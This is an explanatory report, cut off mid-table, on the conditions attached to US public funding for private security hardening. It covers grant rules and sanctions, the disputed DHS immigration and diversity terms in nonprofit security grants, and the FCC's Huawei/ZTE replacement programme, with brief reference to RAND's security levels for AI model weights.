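# Conditions Attached to Public Funding for Private Security Hardening

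## What a recipient agrees to when it takes public security money

Governments sometimes pay for private organisations' security. The United States has paid houses of worship to install cameras and stronger doors, and small telephone companies to replace Chinese-made network equipment. Less visibly, it also pays defence contractors through contract prices that cover the cost of guarding military data. The money comes with conditions, which are duties or prohibitions that a recipient accepts in exchange for public money or other support. Some conditions concern only how the recipient spends the money, while others govern whom it trades with, what it must report to the government and how it treats its staff.

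Security hardening covers the physical, digital and personnel measures that make an organisation harder to attack, infiltrate or steal from, such as vehicle barriers, hardware login keys and background checks. Conditions on hardening money burden some recipients more than others. A bank that already undergoes yearly security examinations loses little by agreeing to one more for the government, while a small charity may have to hire someone to comply. The useful measure is a condition's added cost, meaning what the recipient must spend beyond what law, customers or its own policy already require. A natural first guess is that added cost drives take-up, the share of eligible organisations that apply for and accept the money.

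Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are among the newer candidates for such support. Much of what they need to protect is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of protection. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading state hacking services, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

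### Four legal forms

Before a US agency can pay anyone, it has to choose a legal instrument, and the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 bases the choice on the purpose of the deal. If the main purpose is to help someone carry out a public purpose, the agency uses a grant or a cooperative agreement. The agency is mostly uninvolved after awarding a grant, while a cooperative agreement provides for its "substantial involvement" in the work. In a hardening project, that could mean agency staff approving each phase of the security plan or helping to pick the controls.

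When the government buys something for its own use, it signs a procurement contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. This type of agreement gives it the most control over the result. It writes the specification, inspects the work, can order changes within the contract's scope and can end the contract for its own convenience. It usually requires a supplier's hardening as a term of the sale rather than buying it directly, and the supplier recovers the cost through its prices or overhead rates.

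The fourth form, the other transaction agreement, is a binding agreement separate from the first three. Only agencies with specific authority from Congress can use it. NASA has had that authority since 1958, and the Defense Department and several others got theirs later. Most of the FAR and the grant rules do not apply, so the parties negotiate nearly everything, including audit rights and ownership of inventions. The terms may be lighter than any grant would offer if the company has something the government badly wants, or heavier if its bargaining position is weak.

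### The grant rules in the order a recipient meets them

Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, commonly called the Uniform Guidance, governs grants and cooperative agreements. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued it in 2013 and last revised it in 2024. For now it is guidance, and it binds recipients only through each agency's own regulations, according to *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The statute behind a particular programme takes precedence over it. The full text as of March 2026 is in *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

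An applicant first registers in SAM.gov, the government's database of award recipients, and gets a unique identifier. The agency checks the applicant's record there and assesses its risk, which can include cybersecurity and fraud. If the applicant seems risky, the agency may attach "specific conditions", such as paying only by reimbursement, requiring extra reports, or holding back the next phase until performance in the previous one is acceptable. The agency must explain why it imposed a condition and what the applicant must do to have it lifted. The applicant also signs certifications, often every year, and must promptly disclose credible evidence of fraud, bribery and similar crimes connected with the award.

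The award pays only for allowable costs. A cost is allowable if it is necessary for the work, a prudent person would have paid it in the circumstances, the recipient charges each award only its fair share, and the cost is documented. Guards, barriers, security equipment and consultants all qualify when reasonable. Cybersecurity can count as a direct cost where it relates directly to the award. When a purchase protects more than the funded project, as a company-wide intrusion detection system would, the recipient must split the cost according to benefit, unless the project is to harden the whole company. The recipient may not keep a profit unless the award allows it.

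Recipients with sound financial systems normally get their money in advance, close to when they will spend it. Agencies prefer reimbursement for construction and for recipients under a specific condition, and must pay within 30 days of a reimbursement request. A small organisation may not have the cash to cover its costs until it is reimbursed.

A fixed amount award is a lighter variant. The agency and recipient agree a price for defined results, the agency pays as the recipient reaches milestones, and the recipient files no routine financial reports. If the recipient finishes the work, it keeps any money left over. This looks well suited to hardening jobs with a clear end point, such as installing 40 cameras. However, agencies cannot use it in programmes that require the recipient to share the cost, and it requires good data on what the job should cost.

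The recipient must follow written purchasing procedures, buy competitively above small amounts, keep staff with a conflict of interest out of purchasing decisions, and favour US-made goods where practicable. It may not spend grant or loan money on telecommunications equipment from Huawei or ZTE. For public safety and other security purposes, the ban also covers video and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Those companies make many inexpensive cameras and radios, so the ban affects the kind of equipment that physical security grants tend to fund. The ban comes from section 889 of a 2018 defence law. For grants, it restricts only what the grant money buys, so the recipient can keep using a Hikvision camera that it bought with its own funds. The section is much broader for procurement contracts. It bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses the covered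 equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract.

The agency collects financial and performance reports at least once a year and at most quarterly, unless it has imposed a specific condition. Annual reports are due 90 days after the reporting period ends, and quarterly reports are due after 30 days. Between reports, the recipient must notify the agency of significant developments, including problems and delays, and agency staff may visit the site.

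Recipients also give the government a right to inspect their records, which deserves more attention from those with confidential information. A recipient must keep its records for three years after the final financial report. For as long as it holds them, the agency, its inspector general and the Comptroller General (the head of Congress's audit office) may inspect any records "pertinent to the Federal award" and interview staff about them. A grant for perimeter fencing is unlikely to open a company's research files to inspection, but a grant to protect the servers that hold the research might. The regulation does not define which records are pertinent. Hardening projects also produce lists of security weaknesses, and whether the public can request these depends partly on who holds them. The Freedom of Information Act generally covers records the recipient gives to the agency, subject to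 the act's exemptions, but not records that stay with the recipient.

A nonprofit, university, tribe, or state or local government that spends $1 million or more in federal awards in a fiscal year must hire an independent auditor to carry out a single audit. The auditor examines its accounts and its compliance across federal programmes, so that each agency does not have to send its own auditor. The 2024 revision raised the threshold from $750,000 for fiscal years that began on or after 1 October 2024. A congregation whose only federal money is one $150,000 security grant does not need a single audit.

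The recipient owns equipment bought with the grant but must use it for the funded purpose as long as that purpose lasts, may not pledge it as collateral without approval, and must take inventory at least every two years. It must also make the equipment available to other federally supported projects where this would not interfere. Once the equipment is no longer needed, the recipient has no further obligation for items worth $10,000 or less. For items worth more, the government is entitled to a share in proportion to what it contributed. If a grant covered 80 percent of the price of an X-ray scanner and the recipient later sells it for $20,000, the agency is entitled to $16,000, of which it may let the recipient keep $1,000 for selling costs. The government may also use data produced under the award, and it holds a royalty-free licence for federal purposes to copyrighted work from the award,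 including security software that a company writes with grant money.

Some of the recipient's duties continue after closeout ends the award. The recipient has 120 days to file final reports and pay its remaining bills, and must refund money it has not committed. The equipment rules still apply, and the agency can still disallow a cost after a later audit if it acts within the record retention period.

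### What reaches a for-profit company

Few of these conditions bind a company automatically. Part 200 requires agencies to apply its rules to states, local governments, tribes, universities and nonprofits. Agencies may apply everything except the audit chapter to for-profit organisations, where agency regulations or the programme's statute allow it.

Agencies have used that permission differently. The Energy Department counts companies among the covered entities under the eCFR's *§ 910.122 Applicability* and adds a separate set of changes for them. The State Department applies the administrative chapters to companies, but not the cost principles, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 600.101*. The US Agency for International Development's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *2 C.F.R. § 700.3*, gives the procurement cost rules precedence for US companies. Firms with federal contracts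 will already know those rules. Two companies doing identical hardening work for two agencies could therefore keep their books differently.

| Duty | For-profit company |
|---|---|
| Registration in SAM.gov | Applies, through a separate regulation |
| No grant money for Huawei, ZTE and other banned equipment | Applies, through section 889 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Applies, by statute |
| Exclusion lists and the False Claims Act | Apply |
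| Cost principles | Only if the agency adopts them; some use procurement cost rules |
| Purchasing, reports, records access, equipment, closeout | Only if the agency writes them in |
| Single audit | Does not apply; the agency may require another kind of audit |

For a programme aimed at companies, then, the terms of the award matter more than the general rules in Part 200. An agency could leave out many of the standard conditions to attract reluctant companies. A company therefore has to read the agency's regulations and the award itself, not just Part 200, to find out what it is agreeing to.

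### Sanctions, from mild to severe

If a recipient breaks a condition, the agency's mildest response is to add another, such as more frequent reports. If the agency decides that this will not fix the problem, it can withhold payments until the recipient complies, and must then release the money. It can also disallow the cost of the activity in question, suspend or terminate all or part of the award, or refuse further funding. The agency does not have to try these one at a time, but it must give the recipient an opportunity to object.

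The recipient must refund disallowed costs with interest, and anything it received beyond its entitlement is a debt to the government. A right to recover money already paid when a recipient breaks a condition is called a clawback. The standard grant clawback covers only costs that the recipient should not have charged, or the cost of the non-compliant activity. Individual programmes can set harsher terms, as the CHIPS Act did for chipmakers.

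When an agency terminates an award for a material failure to comply, it also reports the termination in SAM.gov. The record stays there for five years, and other agencies must consider it before making another sizeable award. Debarment is more serious because it bars an organisation from federal grants and contracts across the government, usually for up to three years. For a company with a small security grant and large federal contracts, debarment is a much bigger threat than losing the grant.

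Under the False Claims Act, the penalty can exceed the award. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or a false statement material to one, is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,600 per claim at 2025 rates. Financial reports and payment requests carry a certification that the spending followed the award's terms. A manager who signs a false certification without checking it can be liable, because "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

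Private people can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. In a security programme, the likely plaintiff is an employee who knows that the reported controls do not exist.

In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a case about a research training grant for which the government expected no product in return, a federal appeals court upheld damages based on the full amount the government had paid. On that reasoning, a false statement behind a $2 million grant could cost the recipient $6 million plus penalties. The main protection for recipients is materiality. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the falsehood must have been capable of influencing the decision to pay, that this standard is demanding, and that labelling a term a condition of payment does not by itself make a violation material.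 If an agency knew about a violation and paid anyway, that counts strongly against materiality.

### Termination when priorities change

Unlike those sanctions, a termination clause, which lets the government end an award early, need not depend on the recipient having done something wrong. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance* explains that the order directed OMB to add termination for convenience to the grant rules, which would let agencies end an award without fault, as they already can in procurement. The order also directed agencies to include such a power in the terms of new and existing discretionary grants, as far as the law allows.

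An executive order cannot amend a regulation by itself, and the regulation has not changed. The eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, current to 14 August 2026, lists four ways to end an award. The agency may terminate it for non-compliance, the two sides may agree to end it, or the recipient may end it by sending written notice with its reasons. The agency may also terminate under the award's own terms, including, where the law allows, "if an award no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

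Agencies have relied heavily on the last of these. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) reports terminations worth billions of dollars, often on the ground that awards did not fit the administration's policies. A group of states sued, and on 17 July 2026 a federal district court in Massachusetts held that agencies may not use the clause to end an award solely because of priorities they adopted after making it. The ruling did not restore any money. According to National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026), the court relied partly on the duty in Part 200 to state programme goals in advance, and partly on the constitutional rule that states must accept funding conditions knowingly. The first ground should help a company whose award contains the same clause. It would help less if the award expressly permitted termination for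 convenience, because the company would have agreed to that.

OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a rule proposed on 29 May with 41 other agencies, would let an agency terminate an award whenever it decides that doing so is in its own interest, including when the award fails to serve agency priorities or "the national interest". The law firm Wiley noted in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion New Compliance Mandates* that OMB modelled this on the clause that lets agencies end procurement contracts for convenience. But a contractor whose contract ends this way can generally recover its costs and a profit on finished work, while a grant recipient gets allowable costs, including commitments it properly made before the termination, and no profit. Sam Berger and colleagues argue in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule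 Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* that the rule would make it routine to cancel grants for reasons unrelated to their purpose.

Congress has blocked OMB from finishing the rewrite through 11 December 2026, under a stopgap funding law signed on 2 September. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In mid-November, AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from an association of biologists, was still urging members to press for an extension. As of early December 2026, the 2024 wording remains in force, but the freeze will lapse within days unless Congress acts. The freeze covers the government-wide rule and does not remove a convenience clause that an agency has already put into an award, so a recipient still has to check for one.

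### Four kinds of condition

Conditions differ in what they ask a recipient to change, and they fall into four kinds on that basis.

- **Accounting for the money** covers allowable costs, purchasing procedures, reports, records and audits. The recipient has to show where each dollar went.
- **Security performance** covers terms that require a given level of protection, an incident report or an outside test of the defences.
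- **Limits on other business** restrict dealings that the award does not pay for, such as investment in certain countries or work with certain customers.
- **Unrelated policy aims** use the award to pursue something that is neither sound spending nor security. The disputed immigration and diversity terms in grants to nonprofits belong here.

Nearly all of Part 200 concerns how recipients account for the money. Its one general security duty is to take "reasonable cybersecurity and other measures" to safeguard information, a weak requirement for an organisation funded specifically to become harder to attack. A recipient could buy every item in its approved budget, document each purchase and remain easy to break into without breaching the standard rules. An agency that wants measurable protection has to write it into the programme's goals or the award.

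In a grant, the equipment ban covers only purchases made with federal money, so it is closest to a purchasing rule with a security motive. In a procurement contract, it covers equipment throughout the company and so limits the company's other business. The proposed OMB rule would add more conditions. Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* lists a ban on using federal funds to collaborate with "foreign adversaries", and restrictions on diversity initiatives and on some gender-related services for minors.

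The four kinds of term also impose different burdens. Accounting work is tedious, but a company can estimate its cost, which weighs most on small recipients. The cost of security performance rises with the capability of the attacker the recipient must defend against. A duty to reach SL2 might add nothing for a developer that is already there, while SL5 could cost far more than any plausible grant. When a term limits the recipient's other business, the cost is the revenue the recipient gives up, which may bear no relation to the size of the award. The burden of unrelated policy aims is the hardest to estimate, because much of it is legal uncertainty or a conflict with the recipient's own principles. A recipient that certifies compliance with any of the four takes on False Claims Act risk if the term is material to payment.

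## Security grants to houses of worship and other nonprofits: terms unrelated to security

A synagogue that wants stronger doors can apply for federal funding through the Nonprofit Security Grant Program (NSGP). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the programme. In 2025 DHS added terms on immigration, diversity programmes and boycotts to its grants. Some congregations refused to apply, though several large Jewish organisations urged them to. States and cities challenged the terms in court.

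### How the money reaches a congregation

The US Nonprofit Security Grant Program began in 2004, largely at the urging of Jewish groups, and grew after the 2018 shooting at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. It is open to tax-exempt nonprofits that can show they are at high risk of a terrorist or other extremist attack. Churches, mosques, schools, museums and day camps can qualify.

DHS's *Notice of Funding Opportunity (NOFO) Fiscal Year 2025 Nonprofit Security Grant Program* (2025) sets out the program's rules for that year. The grants can pay for alarms, barriers, security training, hired guards and emergency planning. They also cover firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, but not facial recognition software. A nonprofit could request up to $200,000 per site and $600,000 per state, and did not have to share the cost.

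A nonprofit must apply to a designated state agency, not directly to FEMA, and submit a separate vulnerability assessment for each site. The state forwards applications to FEMA, which decides which to fund. FEMA then makes its award to the state, which passes the money on. The nonprofit pays for the work first and then requests reimbursement, and FEMA reviews each payment request before releasing funds. Because the state is the formal recipient, a congregation's terms depend partly on what its state has agreed with DHS.

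### The terms of April 2025

DHS attaches standard terms to its grants, and these also apply to any organisation that gets the money through a state. It rewrote the terms in March 2025 and again on 18 April, following executive orders on diversity programmes and on "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with immigration enforcement.

Judge William E. Smith described the immigration terms in *State of Illinois, et al. v. Federal Emergency Management Agency, et al* (2025), a case brought by 20 states and the District of Columbia. Recipients had to honour requests for joint operations, information and short-term detention, give federal agents access to detainees, and not publicise enforcement operations. They had to require the same of anyone they passed money to. A synagogue has no detainees, so some of these terms would require nothing of it. But recipients also had to certify that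 they did not run "any program that benefits illegal immigrants". Read literally, that could include a church food pantry that does not ask visitors for immigration papers.

*Chicago et al v. Noem et al* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, quotes the other disputed terms. By accepting an award, a recipient certified that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law, and that it did not take part in a "discriminatory prohibited boycott", a phrase DHS never defined. In *Will federal security grants require synagogues to cooperate with ICE?*, Elia-Shalev reported that the administration had earlier proposed a pledge against boycotts of Israel for disaster relief applicants, then withdrew it after legal and political objections.

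The clawback was much harsher than the usual one for grants, which covers only improper costs. If the Secretary of Homeland Security or her designee decided that a recipient had violated the certification, DHS could suspend or terminate the award, and the recipient would owe the government all the money it had already received. A school that had properly spent $150,000 on cameras could therefore have to repay all of it because of a scholarship programme that the grant never funded. DHS also tied the anti-discrimination term to the False Claims Act by describing compliance with anti-discrimination laws as material to payment.

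### Contradictory notices

For months, nonprofits could not tell whether the immigration terms applied to them. On 6 June 2025, soon after the states sued, government lawyers told the court that the terms would not apply to a range of programmes, including the NSGP. DHS confirmed this in a funding notice on 28 July. On 13 August, FEMA warned in a different notice that an immigration term "may be material" to the award and that DHS could terminate the award for non-compliance, but stated in the same paragraph that the agency had made no final decision.

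The August notice also stated that nonprofits "should not have foreign nationals or noncitizens included". It did not define inclusion, and it required any foreign nationals to be vetted. Applicants also had to submit short biographies and résumés for their leaders and board members, and the résumés were subject to approval. A congregation with a rabbi or imam from abroad had reason to worry about these terms even if it had no immigration programme.

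On 22 August, the Jewish Council for Public Affairs (JCPA 2025) wrote to DHS, pointing out the contradiction and asking it to waive both the immigration and diversity terms. Its chief executive, Amy Spitalnick, told Elia-Shalev she had heard the August wording was a mistake.

DHS replied in November and, according to JCPA, confirmed that the duty to cooperate with immigration officials and "the related immigration certification" did not apply to NSGP awards. It kept the ban on "illegal DEIA" (the A stands for accessibility) but said the ban covered only activities that already violated anti-discrimination law or the Constitution, not lawful community or religious programmes.

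This formally removed much of the burden, but the reporting requirements remained. When a state claims reimbursement for a synagogue's new fence, it must tell FEMA whether the synagogue's work or mission involves supporting "aliens", even if no FEMA money goes to that work, and whether the synagogue has any DEI practices. In February 2026, JTA's *Jewish leaders escalate concerns about unclear political conditions on federal security grants* reported that DHS still had not corrected the official notice. A government FAQ advised nonprofits to consult a lawyer about whether the grant could impose restrictions that conflicted with their beliefs.

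### Refusing, or applying first

The best-known refusal was an open letter launched in August 2025. By mid-October, nearly 70 religious organisations and congregations and more than 120 individual faith leaders had signed it, according to Religion News Service's *Faith groups reject new Trump security grant rules over ICE, DEI*. Most of the organisations were Jewish, including progressive advocacy groups such as Bend the Arc and Jewish Voice for Peace, and congregations such as Kolot Chayeinu in Brooklyn and Temple Beth El in Stamford, Connecticut. The Council on American-Islamic Relations also signed and urged other nonprofits not to apply.

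Some congregations refused on their own. "We do not comply so we will not apply," wrote Jill Maderer, senior rabbi of Rodeph Shalom in Philadelphia. Another rabbi told Elia-Shalev that the government was offering money on condition that his congregation break the commandment to welcome strangers. He spoke anonymously because he feared that publicity would endanger two refugees in the community. His objection had little to do with paperwork, and a larger grant would not have made the condition acceptable to him.

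Other denominations were more cautious. The United Church of Christ's lawyers told members to check that a grant would not let the government dictate their religious activities or associations. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America issued similar guidance.

In favour of applying, Spitalnick argued that the terms would bind an organisation only once it accepted the money, so it could apply, wait to see whether DHS changed them, and decline the grant if it did not. JCPA added that more applications would help show Congress that the programme needed more money. On 2 September 2025 six major organisations, including the Jewish Federations of North America and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), urged all eligible institutions to apply (JTA, *Major Jewish groups urge synagogues to seek federal security grants*). The six organisations were confident that recipients would not have to compromise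 their religious values.

Applying first was sensible for an undecided congregation. It had to prepare the paperwork and disclose information about its leaders, but it kept the chance of a grant worth up to $200,000. It also had plenty of time to decide, since FEMA did not announce the awards until July 2026. Applying first could not satisfy a congregation that objected to taking part at all, and it gave DHS less reason to change the terms, because a large number of applications looks much like consent to them.

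Organisations that urged people to apply also lobbied against the terms. In January 2026, Jewish members of Congress asked DHS to waive every term not directly related to security (Jewish Members of Congress, 2026). In February the Jewish Federations organised a bipartisan letter and, for the first time, publicly called for the conditions to be removed. The immigration exemption is hard to credit to either the boycott or the lobbying, because government lawyers had already offered it in June 2025, before the open letter that August, while defending against the states' lawsuit.

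### More applicants than money

The refusals did not leave money unspent. *Jewish Federations Urge Congress to Fully Fund Security Grants* (Jewish Federations of North America, November 2026) reports that 27 percent of applications were funded in fiscal 2025, the first year under the new terms, down from 43 percent in fiscal 2024. The counts below come from Jewish Insider's *FEMA approves only 27% of 2025 Nonprofit Security Grant applications*.

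| Fiscal year | Money available | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $250 million | 3,470 | 1,821 | 52% |
| 2023 | $305 million | 5,257 | 2,201 | 42% |
| 2024 | $454.5 million | 7,584 | 3,288 | 43% |
| 2025 | $274.5 million | 6,000 | 1,600 | 27% |

Most of the fall between 2024 and 2025 came from the loss of one-time emergency money that was included in the 2024 total, and from larger awards in 2025. The regular appropriation was $274.5 million in both years. Awards rose from roughly $138,000 to $172,000 for each approved application, so the money went to fewer applicants.

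The 27 percent figure overstates applicants' success rate because it counts only applications that states forwarded to FEMA. Jewish Insider's *Nonprofit groups requested more than $1.3 billion in security aid in 2025* (2026) reports that a FEMA spokesperson later said states had received more than 8,000 applications, seeking over $1.3 billion. By that count, about 20 percent of applicants got a grant.

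The two totals for 2025 also make it hard to measure the effect of the terms. Applications fell by about a fifth in the year of the boycott if the 7,584 counted for 2024 were those that states forwarded, but rose if they were all those that states received. Neither comparison separates organisations that objected to the terms from those that missed a deadline or gave up during the delays. Eric Fingerhut, who heads the Jewish Federations, said in February 2026 that the terms had deterred some institutions, but there was no estimate of how many. Nobody appears to have published a count of winners who later turned the money down.

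Applicants requested about five times the money available, so DHS could lose many of them and still spend its whole grant budget. A congregation that chose not to apply went without security equipment such as cameras and slightly improved another applicant's chances. Refusing to apply therefore gave congregations little bargaining power, whatever its moral purpose. This would probably remain true for some time even if Congress provided more money, since the $333.3 million that a Senate subcommittee has proposed would cover only about a quarter of the 2025 requests.

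### Paying first and losing the grant

In August 2026, Representatives Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, and Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat, asked DHS to remove a termination clause from the fiscal 2026 guidance. According to Tenney's office, the clause would let FEMA end an approved grant without reimbursing the nonprofit for security improvements FEMA had agreed to fund. The two lawmakers warned that this would discourage organisations from taking part (*Tenney leads congressional challenge to nonprofit security grant clause*, 2026). The ADL backed their request.

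Suppose a church signs a $150,000 contract for barriers and pays the builder, but FEMA terminates the grant before reimbursing the church. Under the ordinary grant rules, the church could generally recover costs it had properly committed to before the termination. Under the clause as Tenney's office describes it, the church could have to bear the whole cost. Even if termination is unlikely, a congregation without reserves may not be able to take that risk, so the clause would most affect the small organisations that have the fewest other ways to pay for security.

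FEMA's fiscal 2025 notice already allowed it to end awards after reconsidering the programme's goals or priorities. *DHS Grants*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department's approach to terminating and pausing grants had disrupted some programme activities. Religion News Service reported that several Muslim groups said they had lost access to security grants after DHS accused them of links to terrorism.

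### The government's case

DHS defended the immigration terms in court by arguing that Congress had given it broad discretion over homeland security grants and that its mission of preventing terrorism includes immigration enforcement. It said that states were obstructing federal law and that it could reasonably ask grant recipients not to do so. It also argued that the terms were not coercive because they only modified existing programmes.

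Its defence of the diversity term was narrower. It argued that recipients already had to obey anti-discrimination law, so certifying that they did so added nothing, and that any disagreement over a particular programme would be an ordinary legal dispute. If DHS keeps to the reading it gave JCPA, a synagogue that runs lawful programmes for Jews of colour faces little risk. But the Secretary's designee makes the first decision about what is unlawful, and the recipient could lose the whole grant.

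The department also made a broader argument about public money, telling Elia-Shalev that it would no longer fund projects that did not fit the president's priorities. FEMA (2025) contrasted protecting places of worship with spending on climate initiatives and "political pet projects". An elected government may reasonably decide what to buy. That principle supports requiring NSGP grants to be spent on fences and not diversity training, but it is a weaker justification for a rule about what a synagogue does with its own donations.

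### What the law allows

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so a grant condition needs a basis in statute. Judge Manish Shah of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied this rule on 21 November 2025 in a challenge by nine cities and counties to the diversity and boycott terms and the duty to follow executive orders on grants. He found that none of the statutes behind their grants let DHS impose these terms. The government relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, but that law bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin only within federally funded programmes, and the DHS terms also covered activities that recipients paid for themselves.

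Shah blocked the terms for the nine plaintiffs while the case continued, but declined to grant broader relief. The NSGP was not among the nine grant programmes in the lawsuit, so his order did not change the terms of a synagogue's NSGP grant. His reasoning could still help a synagogue that brought its own case.

The First Amendment also limits the conditions that the government can attach to grants to private organisations. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution in order to receive funding to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. The court struck down the condition as applied to the American groups that had sued. The government may choose which activities and messages it funds, but it may not use the funding to control what a recipient says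 outside the funded programme.

A congregation could rely on that case if DHS punished it for declaring itself a sanctuary or for a sermon against deportations. The argument is weaker against a term that bans only illegal discrimination, because much of what that term forbids is conduct rather than speech. Lower courts have disagreed about how far the First Amendment protects boycotts, so it is unsettled whether the argument would work against a term restricting them.

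The Constitution's Spending Clause also protects states. Congress may attach conditions to their funding, but the conditions must be clear, be related to the funding's purpose, and not leave states with no real choice but to accept. In a ruling on 24 September 2025, Smith found the immigration terms unrelated to most of the grants, which paid for things such as dam safety and firefighting. He accepted a possible link for a few programmes, such as Operation Stonegarden, a border security grant. He also found the terms coercive, because states could not replace billions of dollars in emergency funding.

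Smith separately held that DHS had acted arbitrarily, because it imposed the terms on all its grants without explaining why, even though a FEMA official had recommended exempting disaster grants and fire departments. A nonprofit could also argue that DHS acted arbitrarily, but it would have more trouble arguing coercion, because the rule against coercion protects states as governments.

In October 2025 Smith found that DHS had put similar terms into new award letters, even for the states that had won the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *State FEMA Grants Again Wrongly Tied to Immigration, Judge Says* (2025). He said this amounted to bullying. In a memo reported by JTA, DHS limited the ruling to the 21 jurisdictions that had sued and promised to restore the terms if the government won on appeal. Texas, for example, had not sued, so a nonprofit there had to rely on what DHS had told JCPA.

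In June 2026 FEMA added new conditions, on elections, to the Homeland Security Grant Program, a separate counterterrorism fund for states and local governments. Recipients had to give up electronic voting systems, audit at least 5 percent of ballots by hand, and check the citizenship of voters and poll workers in a federal database, according to Protect Democracy's *Protecting public safety and the integrity of U.S. elections from federal attacks* (2026). The group represented Nashville and five other local governments that sued. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported that DHS called the terms "common-sense election security measures". The department would withhold 20 percent of the money until a jurisdiction complied, according to Lucas's *Blue Cities, Counties in Red States Sue Trump Administration* (2026).

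Judge Amir Ali struck down the election terms on 28 September 2026. He held that Congress had not authorised them and that they did not relate to the purpose of the grants (Levy 2026, *Trump can't force election changes by blocking counterterrorism funds to states*). He wrote that FEMA had no power to "extract unfunded reforms from states in exchange for grants" (Knutson 2026, *Judge strikes down Trump's bid to cut states' anti-terror funds*). He cancelled the conditions for every jurisdiction in the country, as the plaintiffs' lawyers explained (Pruski and Lindgrensavage 2026, *Big win for elections and national security*).

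A nationwide order of that kind would help nonprofits much more than Smith's or Shah's, because a congregation seeking a $100,000 grant can rarely afford to sue for its own exemption. No court has issued one for the diversity and boycott terms in the NSGP. In October 2026, the states told the Rhode Island court that DHS was again making grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement, in violation of the court's injunction, according to Law360's *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again*.

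## Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment: payment after proof of work

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, pays small carriers to remove network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. As with the grants to congregations, recipients must incur costs before the government reimburses them. The FCC pays against invoices, inspects the sites, and can demand all the money back if a carrier breaks the rules. Carriers had to follow these terms for almost three years while Congress had provided well under half of what the work would cost.

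### Who could apply, and why they did

Congress ordered the programme, commonly called "rip and replace", in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. Providers with 10 million or fewer customers could apply. The equipment had to date from 30 June 2020 or earlier, and applications closed in January 2022, according to the FCC's programme page. Many recipients are rural phone companies, but others include a Texas school district, a Michigan university and Gogo, which provides wireless service to aircraft.

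Many rural carriers depend on universal service subsidies, federal money for phone and internet service in places where it is expensive to provide. In 2020 the FCC designated Huawei and ZTE as national security threats. Carriers could then no longer use the subsidies to buy the two companies' equipment, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC: Only Five Firms Have Finished 'Rip and Replace' of China Gear* explains. A carrier with a Huawei network could not use this money to expand it or buy spare parts. The FCC's 2020 rules also required subsidised carriers to remove the equipment once Congress had funded the reimbursement programme.

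Those carriers had to remove the equipment anyway to keep their subsidies, so taking the reimbursement money added only deadlines, paperwork and inspections. A carrier without subsidies had more freedom to refuse.

### One carrier, from application to inspection

Stealth Communications, which runs a fibre network in New York, was one of the carriers without that subsidy status. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) describes its participation in the programme.

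Stealth applied in January 2022. Applicants had to submit cost estimates, a timetable, and a plan for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. They could take their estimates from an FCC price catalogue or produce their own with supporting documents. They also had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they would follow the programme's rules. The FCC accepted Stealth on 15 July 2022 and gave it an allocation, which limited what it could later claim but was not itself a payment.

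A recipient then had a year to file its first claim, and a year from the first payment to finish the whole job. Stealth got an extension in 2023 because of supply problems, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026).

A carrier submits invoices for payment to Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that administers the fund. Reviewers check whether the cost is normal for this kind of replacement, how it compares with alternatives, and whether the new equipment does much more than the old. The last check keeps a carrier from using security money to buy a better network than it had. The carrier must also report its progress every 90 days and its spending twice a year.

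By November 2025 Stealth had made more than 170 filings. PolicyRisk's *Information Collection Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission* summarises official estimates that average about three hours per filing, though these also cover companies outside the programme. At that rate Stealth would have spent about 500 hours on paperwork, which is little for a company that has received $38 million. The programme may reimburse a carrier for hiring outside help with its claims.

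The carrier must dispose of the old equipment so that no other network can use it, and keep proof. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) lists the last steps. The dates below apply to carriers that did not get more time to do the work.

| Step | Deadline |
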